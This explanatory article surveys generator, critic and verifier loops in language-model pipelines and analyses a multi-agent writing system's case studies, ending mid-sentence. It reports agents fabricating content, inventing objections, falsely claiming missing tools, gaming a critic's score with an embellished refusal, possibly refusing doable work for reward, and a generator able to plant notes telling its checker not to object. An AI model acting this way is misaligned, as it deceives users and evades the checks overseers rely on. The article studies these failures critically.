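# Generator, critic and verifier loops in language-model pipelines, and how repeated critique changes what they write

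## What the generator, the critic and the verifier do

In a generator, critic and verifier loop, a language model writes text, code or a proof, checkers review it, and the model revises it in response. The checkers are often language models too, sometimes the same model under a different prompt. Engineers build these loops because a model's first draft often contains errors that a second look would catch. But a revision made to satisfy a checker can make an error harder to find instead of removing it.

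Suppose a town council wants a one-page brief on keeping its library open on Sundays, and supplies a folder containing the council's minutes and the library's budget. The generator writes a draft that argues the case well but says Sunday visits rose by 34 per cent in a trial year, although the folder contains no attendance figures. The critic rates the draft's quality 9 out of 10 and suggests shortening the second paragraph. The verifier checks each claim against the folder, finds no support for the 34 per cent, and sends the draft back.

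### Roles, scores and gates

The agent that wrote the brief is the *generator*. The agent that scored it is the *critic*, which judges how good an output is, usually with a number and written advice. A *verifier* decides whether an output, or a claim in it, is correct, and accepts or rejects it. It can be a language model, a compiler, a test suite or a person. The verifier in the example is a *corroborator*, which checks each claim against source documents and blocks the draft if a claim lacks support. Some systems call the generator a composer, author, solver or explorer, and the writing system in the next section has a composer, a corroborator and a critic. One cycle of writing, checking and feedback is a *round*.

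The critic gave the library brief a 9, but strengths can offset weaknesses in a score. Many loops stop when the score reaches an *acceptance threshold*, say 8, so with the critic alone the brief would have gone out after one round with its invented number still in it. The corroborator's check is a *gate*, which the draft has to pass before going further, however good its argument is.

The 34 per cent figure is a *fabrication*, which here means content presented as fact or result that the available evidence does not support. The term doesn't imply intent, and it would apply even if Sunday visits had risen by 34 per cent.

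Verifiers sometimes accept unsupported claims and sometimes reject supported ones. Suppose a brief says that visits rose by 34 per cent, but the minutes it draws on mention only "a rise in visits". A verifier that passes the figure has made a *false acceptance*. If the brief correctly says that Sunday closing would save £18,000, and the verifier blocks the claim because the budget lists the saving as £11,000 and £7,000 on separate lines, it has made a *false rejection*. False rejections do harm that is easy to miss, because they push the generator to cut or distort true claims.

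After the rejection, the generator can try to get past the gate by dropping the figure or arguing from the budget instead. It can also attribute the 34 per cent to a visitor survey that does not exist, and whether that works depends on what the corroborator can read. If the council had asked for the percentage itself, the right output would be an *honest refusal*, which states that the task cannot be done as set with the evidence available and explains why.

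The reliability of an acceptance therefore depends on the check behind it. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks checks in five levels, from highest to lowest: deterministic tests (a program exits without error), written rules, delayed evidence from real use, a model acting as judge, and human sign-off. Macedo classified fifty published loop designs for coding agents by hand and found that half relied mainly on deterministic tests and 22 per cent on a model's judgement. These figures describe the designs and do not measure how well they run. They also come from programming, where deterministic tests are easy to run, and essays have no equivalent test. A corroborator is a partial substitute, because it uses documents from outside the model but still needs a model to read them.

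### How feedback changes a draft without training

A language model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine which continuation is probable for any given text. In most of these loops the weights stay fixed throughout. What changes is the context, the text the model receives before it writes. In the first round the context holds the task. In the second it holds the task, the first draft and the critique, and the same weights assign different probabilities to what comes next. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, write the revision step as

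$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}\left(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t\right)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_0$ to $y_t$ are the drafts so far, $fb_0$ to $fb_t$ are the pieces of feedback, $p_{\text{refine}}$ is the instruction to revise, and the double bar joins texts end to end. The model $\mathcal{M}$ carries no round number because it is the same model every time. Clear the context and the "improvement" is gone: asked for another brief tomorrow, the model is as likely to invent an attendance figure as it was before.

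Feedback can also serve as training data. *Re-ReST* (2024), for example, trains an agent on its own output together with data that a second model, called a reflector, generates by reflecting on the agent's attempts. This training changes the agent's weights, so the effect carries over to new tasks without a critique in the context.

Because a critique works through the generator's context, it acts as another instruction, which the generator may follow even if the critique is wrong.

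### The methods of 2023

In Self-Refine, a single model alternates between generator and critic for at most four rounds. The method added about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains varied widely. With GPT-4, the refined dialogue replies received 74.6 per cent of preferences, against 25.4 per cent for the first attempts, while accuracy on mathematical word problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. Madaan and colleagues attribute the failure in mathematics to the feedback step, because in 94 per cent of cases ChatGPT commented that everything in its own solution looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Specific feedback also helped when the task was to rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment. Revisions scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with no feedback.

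*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents that act over many steps. An Actor attempts a task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns a failure into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the Actor reads before trying again. In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, with a crude Evaluator that flagged an attempt when the agent kept repeating itself or took more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose by 20 points, but the program checked each answer against the reference answer between attempts and told the agent whether it matched, so the agent did not have to detect its own errors.

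*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model tools for checking its output: Google for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics, and Perspective, an online service that rates how toxic a text is. These tools mostly do the work of a verifier. The paper also tested the loop without tools, with the model supplying its own evidence. On three question-answering sets, ChatGPT gained 7.7 points with search (on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer) and 2.3 without. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 with search and nothing without. The mathematics results support the paper's general conclusion about external feedback less clearly. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it, while text-davinci-003 gained 2.1 with it and lost 1.8 without. The probability of a toxic continuation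 fell from 0.192 to 0.040, but this is weaker evidence than a fall on a separate measure would be, because Perspective supplied both the feedback and the final score.

Multi-agent debate has no separate critic. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of a model answer independently, then each reads the others' answers and updates its own, usually for two rounds. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77 per cent for a single copy to 85 per cent with debate, compared with 81 per cent for a simple majority vote. Accuracy on short biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0 to 73.8 per cent, partly because the copies disagreed about facts they were uncertain of and left them out. Du and colleagues also found that the copies changed their answers to agree with each other rather easily, and that prompts that made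 them less ready to do so led to longer debates and better answers.

### Self-correction without outside information

Much of this work left it unclear where the improvement came from. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated this by removing outside information. They define *intrinsic self-correction* as a model's attempt to correct its answer with no feedback except its own. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program with the correct answers stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. CommonSenseQA, in the table, is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

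| Model and test | First answer (% correct) | Loop stopped by the correct answer | Two rounds, no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The program with the answer key is a verifier that never makes a false acceptance or a false rejection. Under it accuracy cannot fall, because the loop never touches a correct answer, and on a multiple-choice test a rejection by itself narrows the options. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The arithmetic is unkind to strong models here: at 95.5 per cent, GPT-4 has about 21 correct answers to spoil for every wrong one it could repair. (The GPT-4 runs used 200 questions per test, so its fall on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions.)

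Some of the damage came from the wording of the review prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which presumes there are some. When GPT-4-Turbo was given a more neutral prompt, to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5 to 91.0. But Llama-2, an open-weight model, fell from 62.0 to 41.5 under the same neutral prompt, so the wording can't have been the only cause.

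Huang and colleagues raised two further objections, both about unfair comparisons. One is that debate with three agents and two rounds uses nine responses, so it should be compared with a majority vote over nine independent responses. When they reran debate on the full GSM8K test set, it scored 83.0 per cent, while the vote scored 88.2. On that evidence, debate helps in school mathematics because it produces several samples, and the critique adds nothing. I would not extend this to every task, because Du and colleagues report cases in which all the copies of the model began wrong and ended right, which no vote could have achieved.

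On that evidence, debate helps with school mathematics because it produces several samples, and the critique adds nothing. This may not hold for every task. Du and colleagues report cases in which all the copies began with wrong answers and ended with the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have achieved.

The other objection is that feedback can supply a requirement the original prompt left unclear. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that required using all of 20 to 30 given concepts in a text, but this requirement was clear only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, a single pass scored 81.8, and adding the refinement loop lowered the score to 75.1.

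### What later work changed

These results describe models from 2023. A survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, attributes the failures to particular models, prompts and tasks rather than to a universal inability. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' step-by-step reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models corrected them within the same response, including models without special training for long reasoning. Unlike Huang's second-pass review, this test does not risk spoiling a finished, correct answer, because the model recovers from the error partway through its solution. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such corrections remain isolated cases, but it relies on an illustrative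 example and does not measure how often they occur.

Stronger models also change when a separate checker is worth having. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that with a newer Claude the checking agent became unnecessary for tasks the generator already handled reliably but remained useful for tasks at the edge of the generator's ability. Better models do not remove every weakness, however. Cai and colleagues point out that similar agents may share the same error, which would make their agreement poor evidence, and that a generator can exploit a flawed validator.

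### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

The same Anthropic engineer took the idea of pairing a generator with an evaluator from generative adversarial networks, and the comparison is common. It is a loose one. In the original design by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample came from real data. Both train on one quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

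$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's judgement reaches the generator as a gradient, a list of derivatives that shows which way to adjust each of the generator's weights. This requires the path from weights to judgement to be differentiable. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks notes that standard backpropagation therefore can't train a generator with discrete output, which includes text.

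In most language-model pipelines, no gradient passes between the agents. The critic returns written advice, and the generator's weights don't change. Shinn and colleagues call their written lessons a "semantic" gradient, but Reflexion computes no derivatives. The critic usually doesn't learn either. Anthropic's evaluator did get better at finding bugs, because the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements they disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt.

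The mathematical guarantee behind generative adversarial networks does not carry over either. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, the generator's output comes to match the distribution of the real data exactly. The proof assumes that the discriminator trains on real samples. A critic given only a draft and a list of criteria has no real samples to compare the draft with, and nothing in the loop ensures that drafts become more accurate as the critic rates them more highly. Some newer systems train the critic along with the generator, which brings them closer to the original adversarial networks. In other systems, "adversarial" means only that a prompt tells one of the agents to find fault.

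## A writing system that went from fabrication to refusal

The Perseverance Composition Engine is a program in which several language-model agents write a document from a folder of sources. William Waites of the University of Southampton built it. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), he compares it to a human institution, where separate roles and restricted access to information can produce reliable work from unreliable people. Once, when given an assignment that its source could not support, the system invented the missing content in its first draft but refused to supply it in its fourth.

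The paper has a draft, dated 1 February 2026, and a finished version from later that month. In the draft, the system wrote about itself using its own source code and Waites's notes, while Waites gave instructions and corrected mistakes. For the finished version, it also analysed its own logs. The published accounts of its behaviour therefore come largely from the system itself, though Waites wrote the draft's epilogue alone.

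### How a draft moves through the loop

The earliest prototype wrote job applications, and a cover letter is still a good example of how the loop works. The letter has to be both accurate and persuasive. *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) assigns these two demands to different agents because they are in tension.

Suppose the folder holds an applicant's CV and some notes. The *Composer*, which is the system's generator, writes a letter claiming that the applicant once led a team of twelve. The *Corroborator* compares the letter with the folder and returns one of two verdicts, SUBSTANTIATED or FABRICATED. One unsupported claim is enough for the second. If the CV mentions no team, the letter goes back to the Composer with an explanation of what is missing. (The February draft and the post on agent coordination call this agent the Checker.)

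A letter that passes goes to the *Critic*, which receives the text and the task specification but not the folder. The Critic writes comments and gives a score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 85, the usual acceptance threshold, the letter returns to the Composer, whose message history now holds both checkers' comments from every earlier round. The revised letter then goes through the Corroborator again, even if the Composer only changed it to meet the Critic's objections. This order matters because a request for a more striking second paragraph could easily lead the Composer to put the team of twelve back in.

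For a draft $d$, a task specification $T$ and a folder of sources $S$, the loop releases the draft when

$$V(d, T, S) = \text{SUBSTANTIATED} \quad \text{and} \quad C(d, T) \geq 85$$

where $V$ is the Corroborator's verdict and $C$ is the Critic's score. The sources appear only in the first condition.

The prompts set the standard for each role. The Corroborator must trace every substantive assertion to a document and treat "mostly verified" as a failure, though it may accept an argument whose reasoning is clear. The Critic must act as an experienced reviewer, and its score is supposed to estimate the chance that a reputable peer-reviewed journal would accept the text. The Composer must not fabricate, and it must produce only the document, without commentary. If a task makes no sense, the Composer can therefore say so only in the draft, which the other two agents judge as a draft.

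Four more agents surround this loop. The Concierge discusses the task with the user and writes the specification, the Commutator decides where the work goes next, the Curator keeps the document catalogue, and the Compressor shortens overlong message histories. Only the Concierge may ask the user a question, and a prompt shared by all the agents tells later ones not to. *Perseverance Composition Engine* (Waites, 2026), the description that accompanies the software, lists five agents in the current release. Its example configuration runs the Composer and the Critic on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but leaves the Corroborator on the default model, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The runs in the paper used Claude 4.5 models.

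People can overrule the checks. When the agents could not agree on what had happened in one of the draft's case studies, Waites accepted the Composer's version over the Critic's objections. The finished paper's appendix also includes a note to the Corroborator that it need not object to certain claims, because the human author vouches for them. Such a note is harmless when a person knowingly adds it, but the Composer could also add one itself, since it writes the text that the Corroborator checks.

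### Why the Critic cannot open the sources

Waites added the separation to fix a problem in the prototype. Each agent had instructions in its prompt to use only certain categories of document, but its tool descriptions still listed the others. The agents often ignored the instructions, however strongly Waites worded them, and opened documents they were not supposed to use. Waites then moved the restriction from the prompts to the interface through which agents request documents.

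Every document now has a visibility label. Sources carry the label CANDIDATE, which makes them available to the Composer, the Corroborator and the Curator. Agents find documents by calling listing functions, and the Critic does not have the one for CANDIDATE documents, so no wording in a prompt or draft can make it list them. The database would also reject any request from the Critic for a CANDIDATE document. Another label, CRITIC, reserves a document for the Critic alone.

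Waites keeps the Critic away from the sources because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may credit the draft with it, even if the draft never presents it. In the cover-letter example, a reviewer who had read an excellent reference in the folder might not notice that the letter fails to mention it. A Critic that sees only the letter has to judge it as an employer would.

The Corroborator is separate from the Composer for different reasons. An agent that writes and checks at the same time has to divide its attention, and it tends to judge its own work leniently. Older results on self-correction support the second reason, since ChatGPT usually found nothing wrong with its own mathematics.

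The first reason has less support. The February draft cites Tomkins and colleagues (2017) for the claim that visible sources bias a reviewer, but their study compared single-blind with double-blind peer review, which differ in whether reviewers know who wrote the paper. Waites also reports no run in which the Critic could read the sources. The finished paper proposes two comparisons as future work, one with a single agent that performs every role and one with agents that are told about the boundaries but not forced to follow them.

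It is also unclear how much information about the sources reaches the Critic indirectly. According to the February draft, the Critic has access to its own earlier reviews but not to the corrections the Corroborator required. In the finished paper, however, it has a function for listing feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports. In the short program that Waites published in March 2026, the critic receives the verdict, the draft and the checker's commentary, so a comment such as "the CV mentions no team" gives it some information about the CV.

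Waites attributes the separation in that program to the *types*, which declare what kind of data each connection between agents carries and which a compiler can check before anything runs. The program ensures that no connection delivers the source folder to the critic, but no connection delivers it to the checker either. The checker's only input there is the composer's output, so it must get the sources through its individual settings, which the published program omits. The difference between the two agents therefore still depends on which tools each one has.

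### The impossible assignment

The specification asked for a summary of a literature review, covering its main themes, key authors and conceptual frameworks. The source was actually the raw transcript of a partly failed search in Google Scholar Labs, a search tool for academic papers, and contained only titles, authors' names and snippets. The Concierge and the Commutator both have access to the document store, but neither resolved the mismatch before the assignment reached the Composer.

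| Round | What the Composer submitted | Corroborator's verdict | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | FABRICATED | none |
| 2 | An admission that the source did not fit the task, with a request for clarification | Accounts differ | none |
| 3 | A structured bibliography taken from the transcript | SUBSTANTIATED | 28 |
| 4 | An explicit refusal with four alternatives | SUBSTANTIATED | 85 |
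| 5 | An elaborated refusal, with strategies for preventing such mismatches | SUBSTANTIATED | 92 |

The Corroborator's contribution is clearest in the first round. The draft had the fluent set of themes that the specification required, and the Critic had no transcript to compare it with, so the Critic alone might well have passed it. The Corroborator had the transcript, found no such themes in it, and stopped the draft before the Critic could score it.

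The second draft was more honest, but it did not pass either. The finished paper's main text reports a FABRICATED verdict for it. The paper's table lists that verdict only for the first round and describes the second as offering nothing to substantiate, although the table's caption, like the main text, has the Corroborator rejecting both. If the Corroborator marked the second draft FABRICATED, and the draft contained no other unsupported claim, this was a false rejection, because the mismatch the draft reported was real. The accounts may disagree because neither of the two verdicts fits a draft that is true but contains no deliverable. Waites has released the project logs under the identifier *pouncing-siamese-deluxe-reggae*, so readers can check the original verdict. Whichever verdict the Corroborator gave, the loop required another draft even though the Composer had admitted the problem.

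The third draft listed what the transcript actually contained. The Corroborator passed it, but the Critic gave it 28, objecting that the Composer had extracted information when the task called for curation. Without the Critic, the loop could have ended there, and the user would have received an accurate bibliography instead of the summary, possibly with no explanation.

In the fourth round the Composer wrote, "I will not fabricate thematic synthesis. That would be dishonest." It documented the mismatch and offered four alternatives for whoever had authority over the task, though the paper does not list them. The Critic gave this draft 85 and called it "institutional design working correctly". The fifth draft developed the refusal further and scored 92.

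The fifth round is odd because 85 is the usual acceptance threshold. The March 2026 program releases a draft that scores exactly 85. The finished paper refers in one place to a score that reaches the threshold and in another to scores that exceed it. The extra round would make sense if the score had to exceed 85, or if this project had a higher threshold, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Together, the two checks ranked the Composer's approaches. Inventing the synthesis and only admitting the problem both failed. An accurate list passed with a low score, and a refusal that offered alternatives passed with a high one. The Corroborator eliminated the invented synthesis, but it passed both the list and the refusal, so the 57-point difference between those two came from the Critic alone.

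The Composer never tried grouping the papers tentatively by their titles and snippets while stating that it had not read them. That would also have been honest, and it might have given the user more than either the list or the refusal. We can't tell from the scores where the Critic would have ranked it.

### Whether the system had instructions to refuse

In the university's repository record, Waites's *Artificial organisations* describes the progression from fabrication to refusal as "behaviour neither instructed nor individually incentivised". Both parts of the claim need qualification.

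The Composer's prompt forbade fabrication, and the prompt shared by all the agents instructed them to acknowledge uncertainty instead. If the Composer could not write the synthesis without inventing it, following those instructions meant not writing it. The prompts did not tell the Composer to offer alternatives or explicitly tell it to refuse, so the Composer came up with the form of the fourth draft itself, but much of the substance was already in the instructions.

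In Waites's defense, the Composer had the same instructions in the first round and fabricated anyway, so the instructions were not enough by themselves, and the Corroborator's rejection plausibly made the difference. On this reading, the loop got the Composer to follow an instruction it had initially failed to follow. That result is useful, though narrower than refusal emerging without instruction, and it is consistent with Waites's experience of the prototype, where agents did not follow their prompts until the software enforced the rule.

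The finished paper explains the outcome by saying that the scoring mechanism made honest refusal optimal. This can be reconciled with the abstract if it is read with emphasis on the word "individually", since no agent was assigned refusal as a goal and the advantage of refusing came from two checks that each served another purpose. But the Critic did score refusal far above accurate extraction, and the Composer read the Critic's comments. From the first review onwards, the Composer could therefore see at least some of the Critic's preferences, although the February draft claims that it cannot see them and so cannot tailor its arguments to them.

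The score of 85 cannot have caused the Composer's first explicit refusal, because the Composer wrote it before the Critic had scored any refusal. At that point the Composer had only the rejections, the score of 28 and the accompanying comments to go on, though these may have been enough to steer it away from the other moves. The 85 did come before the fifth draft, which extended exactly what the Critic had praised.

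The Critic's prompt defines the score as the likelihood that a good journal would accept the text. A statement refusing to write a literature summary would have almost no chance of acceptance, yet the Critic gave it 85. The Critic seems to have judged the draft as an example of responsible conduct rather than as a journal submission.

That standard may have come from the theory the system was helping to write. The finished paper acknowledges that the system had access to theoretical frameworks while it worked on the case, and that these shaped how it expressed the refusal. According to a note on the title page of the February draft, Waites preserved the draft because it had served as a reference document in a failed task, which was to expand the paper's background section from inadequate sources. During that task, the system "spontaneously requested" a case study on honest refusal under impossible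 constraints. This description fits the search-transcript assignment, but the note gives no project identifier.

If the two are the same task, the Composer's reference material contained something close to a script. The February draft's abstract presents honest refusal as one of the paper's main findings. The draft's background section proposes that agents with impossible tasks should signal the problem and pass it to "processes with authority to abort, reset, or modify". The fourth draft similarly offered alternatives to decision-makers. The February draft also describes an earlier refusal as "evidence of working design", and the Critic praised the fourth draft in similar terms.

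If the February draft carried the usual label for sources, the Critic could not open it but could still have picked up the idea from the text it was reviewing. In that case, the Critic judged the refusal by a standard taken from the refusal itself. The similar wording does not prove this, but it makes the case weak evidence about what the same loop would do with other documents, such as a cover letter or a council brief.

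The finished paper concedes much of this. It limits its claim to this instance and this architecture, and accepts that the evidence cannot distinguish the architecture's effect from simple instruction-following. Its other supporting evidence includes a set of rejected drafts about the system's memory functions. The paper calls these drafts non-reflexive, although the system was again writing about itself. Those rejections and the figures for the wider set of projects concern how the Corroborator detects fabrication, and the only part of this evidence that concerns refusal is an earlier project, *operable-gusty-virtual-spirits*.

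### The earlier refusal

The task in that project was to correct one error in a section about the system's own agents. The section called the Concierge stateless, meaning that it keeps no record between exchanges. According to the specification, the Concierge remembers a conversation within a session and resets only between projects. Waites reports five rounds.

In the first round, the Composer made the correction, and the Corroborator accepted it as consistent with the code and with observed use. In the second, the Composer backed away from the correction, citing an earlier objection that the Corroborator had never made. In the third, it claimed to have no access to tools it had already used. In the fourth, it found code that seemed to contradict the specification, and avoided the conflict by reinterpreting what counted as part of the system. The Corroborator marked the drafts from rounds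 two to four FABRICATED.

In the fifth round the Composer stated the conflict openly. It said the code creates a new Concierge each time, with no lasting message history for the session, so it could not honestly make the correction. It also asked whether the specification described the real design or was "a test of instruction-following". The Corroborator returned SUBSTANTIATED.

This case does give Waites some support. The Composer stopped making excuses after three rejections, and the account mentions no high score for refusing that might have encouraged it to stop. The Corroborator also caught two excuses that a comparison with the source documents alone would probably have missed. Its memory of previous rounds let it recognise the invented objection from its own history and the false claim about tools from the Composer's earlier use of them.

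The finished paper also says that the agent in this project had no access to theoretical frameworks about institutional design, which is hard to reconcile with the assignment. In the February draft, the section under revision has "Operationalising Organisational Theory in Architecture" in its heading, and it explains each agent through theories of how institutions divide work and restrict information. An earlier version may have contained less theory, but the account doesn't mention one.

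The verdicts have a more basic problem. In the first round the Corroborator accepted that the Concierge keeps a record of the session, and in the fifth it accepted a draft reporting that the code shows no such record. The February draft acknowledges that the two claims cannot both be true, so if SUBSTANTIATED means that the evidence supports the claims, at least one verdict was a false acceptance. But according to the draft, the Corroborator gave the last verdict because the Composer had shown integrity under ambiguity. If so, the Corroborator had stopped checking claims and begun judging conduct, as the Critic seems to have done with the search transcript.

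The refusal may have preserved a mistake. According to the February draft, settling the question would take someone with direct knowledge of the design. Waites wrote the software and directed the work on the paper, so the correction presumably came from someone with that knowledge. Yet the draft still describes the Concierge as stateless. The Composer was right to report a conflict it could not resolve, but the account does not establish that it should have left the correction out.

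The account also doesn't explain why the project continued after a successful first round. A low score from the Critic could explain it, but Waites gives no scores for this project. The project went from an accepted correction through several excuses to a refusal, whereas the search-transcript case began with fabrication. A request for clarification received a SUBSTANTIATED verdict here, but the loop rejected a similar request in the search-transcript case.

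### What the score of 92 measured

After five rounds, the user still had no literature summary. But the fourth draft was an honest refusal that explained why the source could not support the task and described what could happen next, which was far more useful than invented themes. If the user had relied on the first draft, the error might have carried over into a published paper.

The fifth draft is harder to defend, though its score rose by seven points. It presented the refusal as an institutional success and added prevention strategies. Those might interest the person who runs the system, but the specification had not asked for them, and they did not help the user get a summary.

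*In-context reward hacking* occurs when an evaluator's score rises over several rounds without a matching rise in real quality, while the model's weights stay the same. The last step of this case fits that description but doesn't establish it, because a seven-point difference between two reviews by a language model could be chance and Waites reports no independent assessment of the drafts. The most reasonable reading is that the fourth draft succeeded as a refusal and the fifth draft's extra points reflect the Critic's preferences.

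The larger risk is that the Composer could refuse tasks it is able to do. The Critic's score depends on the draft and the specification, not on the sources. If the folder had contained fifty complete papers and the Corroborator had made no comments, the Critic would have had no grounds to score the same refusal differently. It would have been up to the Corroborator to stop the refusal.

That would be easy if the draft falsely stated that the folder contained only titles and snippets. It would be much harder if the draft claimed that the papers were too varied for a responsible synthesis, because that is a judgement about the sources, and a Corroborator that accepts clear arguments might pass it. Both outcomes occurred in the earlier project, where the Corroborator rejected a false claim about missing tools but later accepted a disputed reading of the code.

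A direct test would give the system the same specification many times, sometimes with the search transcript and sometimes with complete papers. If the Composer refused only when given the transcript, the loop would be distinguishing impossible tasks from possible ones. If it also refused when given the papers, and the Critic still scored those refusals highly, refusal would have become another way to get a high score. The published cases include no such comparison.

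The February draft also suggests adding "aporia pathways" (from the Greek for an impasse), through which an agent could report that a task is impossible and hand it to someone with the authority to change or cancel it. A refusal sent this way would not need a score, so the Composer would have no reason to embellish it. The user would still have to check whether the refusal was justified. But in the search-transcript case, the plain admission in the second round could have gone straight to the user, three rounds before the loop reached its score of 92.

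## What 474 projects of the writing system show

The refusal over the search transcript came from one of the 474 projects that the Perseverance Composition Engine processed while Waites was developing his paper. A project is one small job, such as drafting a section or organising documents, and can run for several rounds. Most of the published totals and averages cover only part of the set, and the part varies from figure to figure.

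| Measure | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 327 (69.0%) | 474 projects |
| Drafts with the verdict FABRICATED | 381 (52.0%) | 733 checked documents |
| Projects with both verdicts among their drafts | 94 (56.3%) | 167 projects with verdicts |
| Mean rise in the Critic's score, first to last | 24.91 points (78.85%) | 98 projects with scores |
| Mean number of rounds | 4.30 | 154 projects |
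| Mean cost | $0.29 | completed projects |

Of the other projects, 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. Among the 167 with verdicts, 47 had only SUBSTANTIATED drafts and 26 had only FABRICATED ones.

At least 160 completed projects have no recorded verdict from the Corroborator, even if all 167 projects with verdicts were completed. Many of these may not have needed fact-checking, such as jobs organising documents. Users decided when a project was complete or not worth continuing, so the 69 per cent completion rate does not measure how often drafts passed the two checks. The "79% quality improvement" in the abstract comes from about a fifth of the projects.

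The cost of $0.29 excludes failed projects, which cost $0.20 on average, and aborted ones, which cost $0.59. Dividing the total bill of $149.22 by the 327 completed projects gives $0.46 each. That bill covers only the model charges for the core loop, and Waites estimates a more realistic total of $500, or about $1.53 per completed project. This is still cheap, but it excludes his own time, and he describes the human direction as sustained across roughly 500 projects.

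### Six rejections in a row

One task was to write a section on the system's institutional memory, meaning its records of past work and how later projects use them. Six consecutive projects received FABRICATED verdicts before the section passed, and Waites's February draft gives the Corroborator's objection in each.

The first text claimed that the system fully tracked provenance, the record of which documents a text came from, but the Corroborator found that the system stored drafts and feedback separately, with no links between them. The second said that the Curator directed the Composer, although users do that. The third said that the Curator indexed automatically, which the Corroborator could not find in the code. The fourth described agents navigating a "provenance graph", but the code contained no such data structure. The fifth claimed that agents routinely used metadata (labels stored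 with each document, such as its project and score) to decide what was relevant, but the Corroborator objected that they had no tool for searching it. The sixth presented as routine one occasion when a user had told the system to consult labelled earlier work.

All six texts described something a system like this could plausibly do. The Corroborator distinguished what they described from what the code did, and a single event from normal behaviour.

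It took three more projects to produce a section that passed, which claimed less than earlier drafts but was more specific. The software did not change. The first project tied each claim to a code or configuration file. The second described what users can do with the system instead of what it does by itself, so in the new text users decided when to add metadata and the Curator carried out their instructions. The third made clear who instructs whom, because ambiguous pronouns and passive constructions had turned precise claims into overstatements in earlier drafts.

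This is fairly good evidence that the Corroborator's feedback can make a text more accurate. In the draft's epilogue, however, Waites calls the agent "obstreperous" and maintains that the evidence it required was available in the machine's observed behaviour. The finished paper, which the system drafted, treats all six rejections as correct because the documentation was inadequate even where the capability existed. Both views can be right about some of the claims. A Corroborator that reads only the documents it is given has to reject a true claim about behaviour that nobody has written down, and the user then has to supply the record or drop the claim.

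The fifth rejection is harder to defend. The Corroborator had objected that no tool for "metadata-filtered document retrieval" existed, but the section in the February draft describes one tool that filters documents by visibility, type or project, and another that retrieves their metadata. Perhaps the tools were missing from the evidence the Corroborator had in that project, or only the Curator could use them. Otherwise, either the rejection or the later acceptance was a mistake. Waites also settled the published account of this case study by overruling the Critic.

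### What an even split of verdicts can mean

Waites links this episode to the wider figures, arguing that 52 per cent rejections and 48 per cent acceptances are a sign of genuine quality control. The Corroborator would be a formality if it passed nearly every draft and an obstacle if it rejected nearly every one, so he takes the balanced split to suggest that it was distinguishing good drafts from bad.

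The split can't support that conclusion. Let $\pi$ be the share of drafts that really contain an unsupported claim, $s$ the share of those drafts that the Corroborator rejects, and $f$ the share of sound drafts that it rejects by mistake. The overall rejection rate is

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

The logs give $r = 0.52$ and none of the other three quantities. Each of the following invented Corroborators would have rejected exactly 381 of the 733 documents:

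| Corroborator | Drafts with unsupported claims | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 381 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 660 | 297 | 18 |
| Too strict | 147 | 0 | 234 |
| Ignores the draft and rejects 52% at random | 400 | 192 | 173 |

A lopsided split between accepted and rejected drafts would not have shown how accurate the Corroborator was either. If 95 per cent of the Composer's drafts were sound, a perfect Corroborator would accept 95 per cent of all drafts. The phrase "52% fabrication detection" in the paper's conclusion is easy to misread, because 52 per cent is the share of drafts rejected and the share of fabrications caught is unknown.

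The 94 projects with mixed verdicts raise the same difficulty. Waites takes them as a sign that early fabrications gave way to corrected drafts. That is what happened with the search transcript, but random verdicts would also produce mixtures. For a project with four drafts and a 52 per cent chance of rejection each time, the probability of getting both verdicts at least once is

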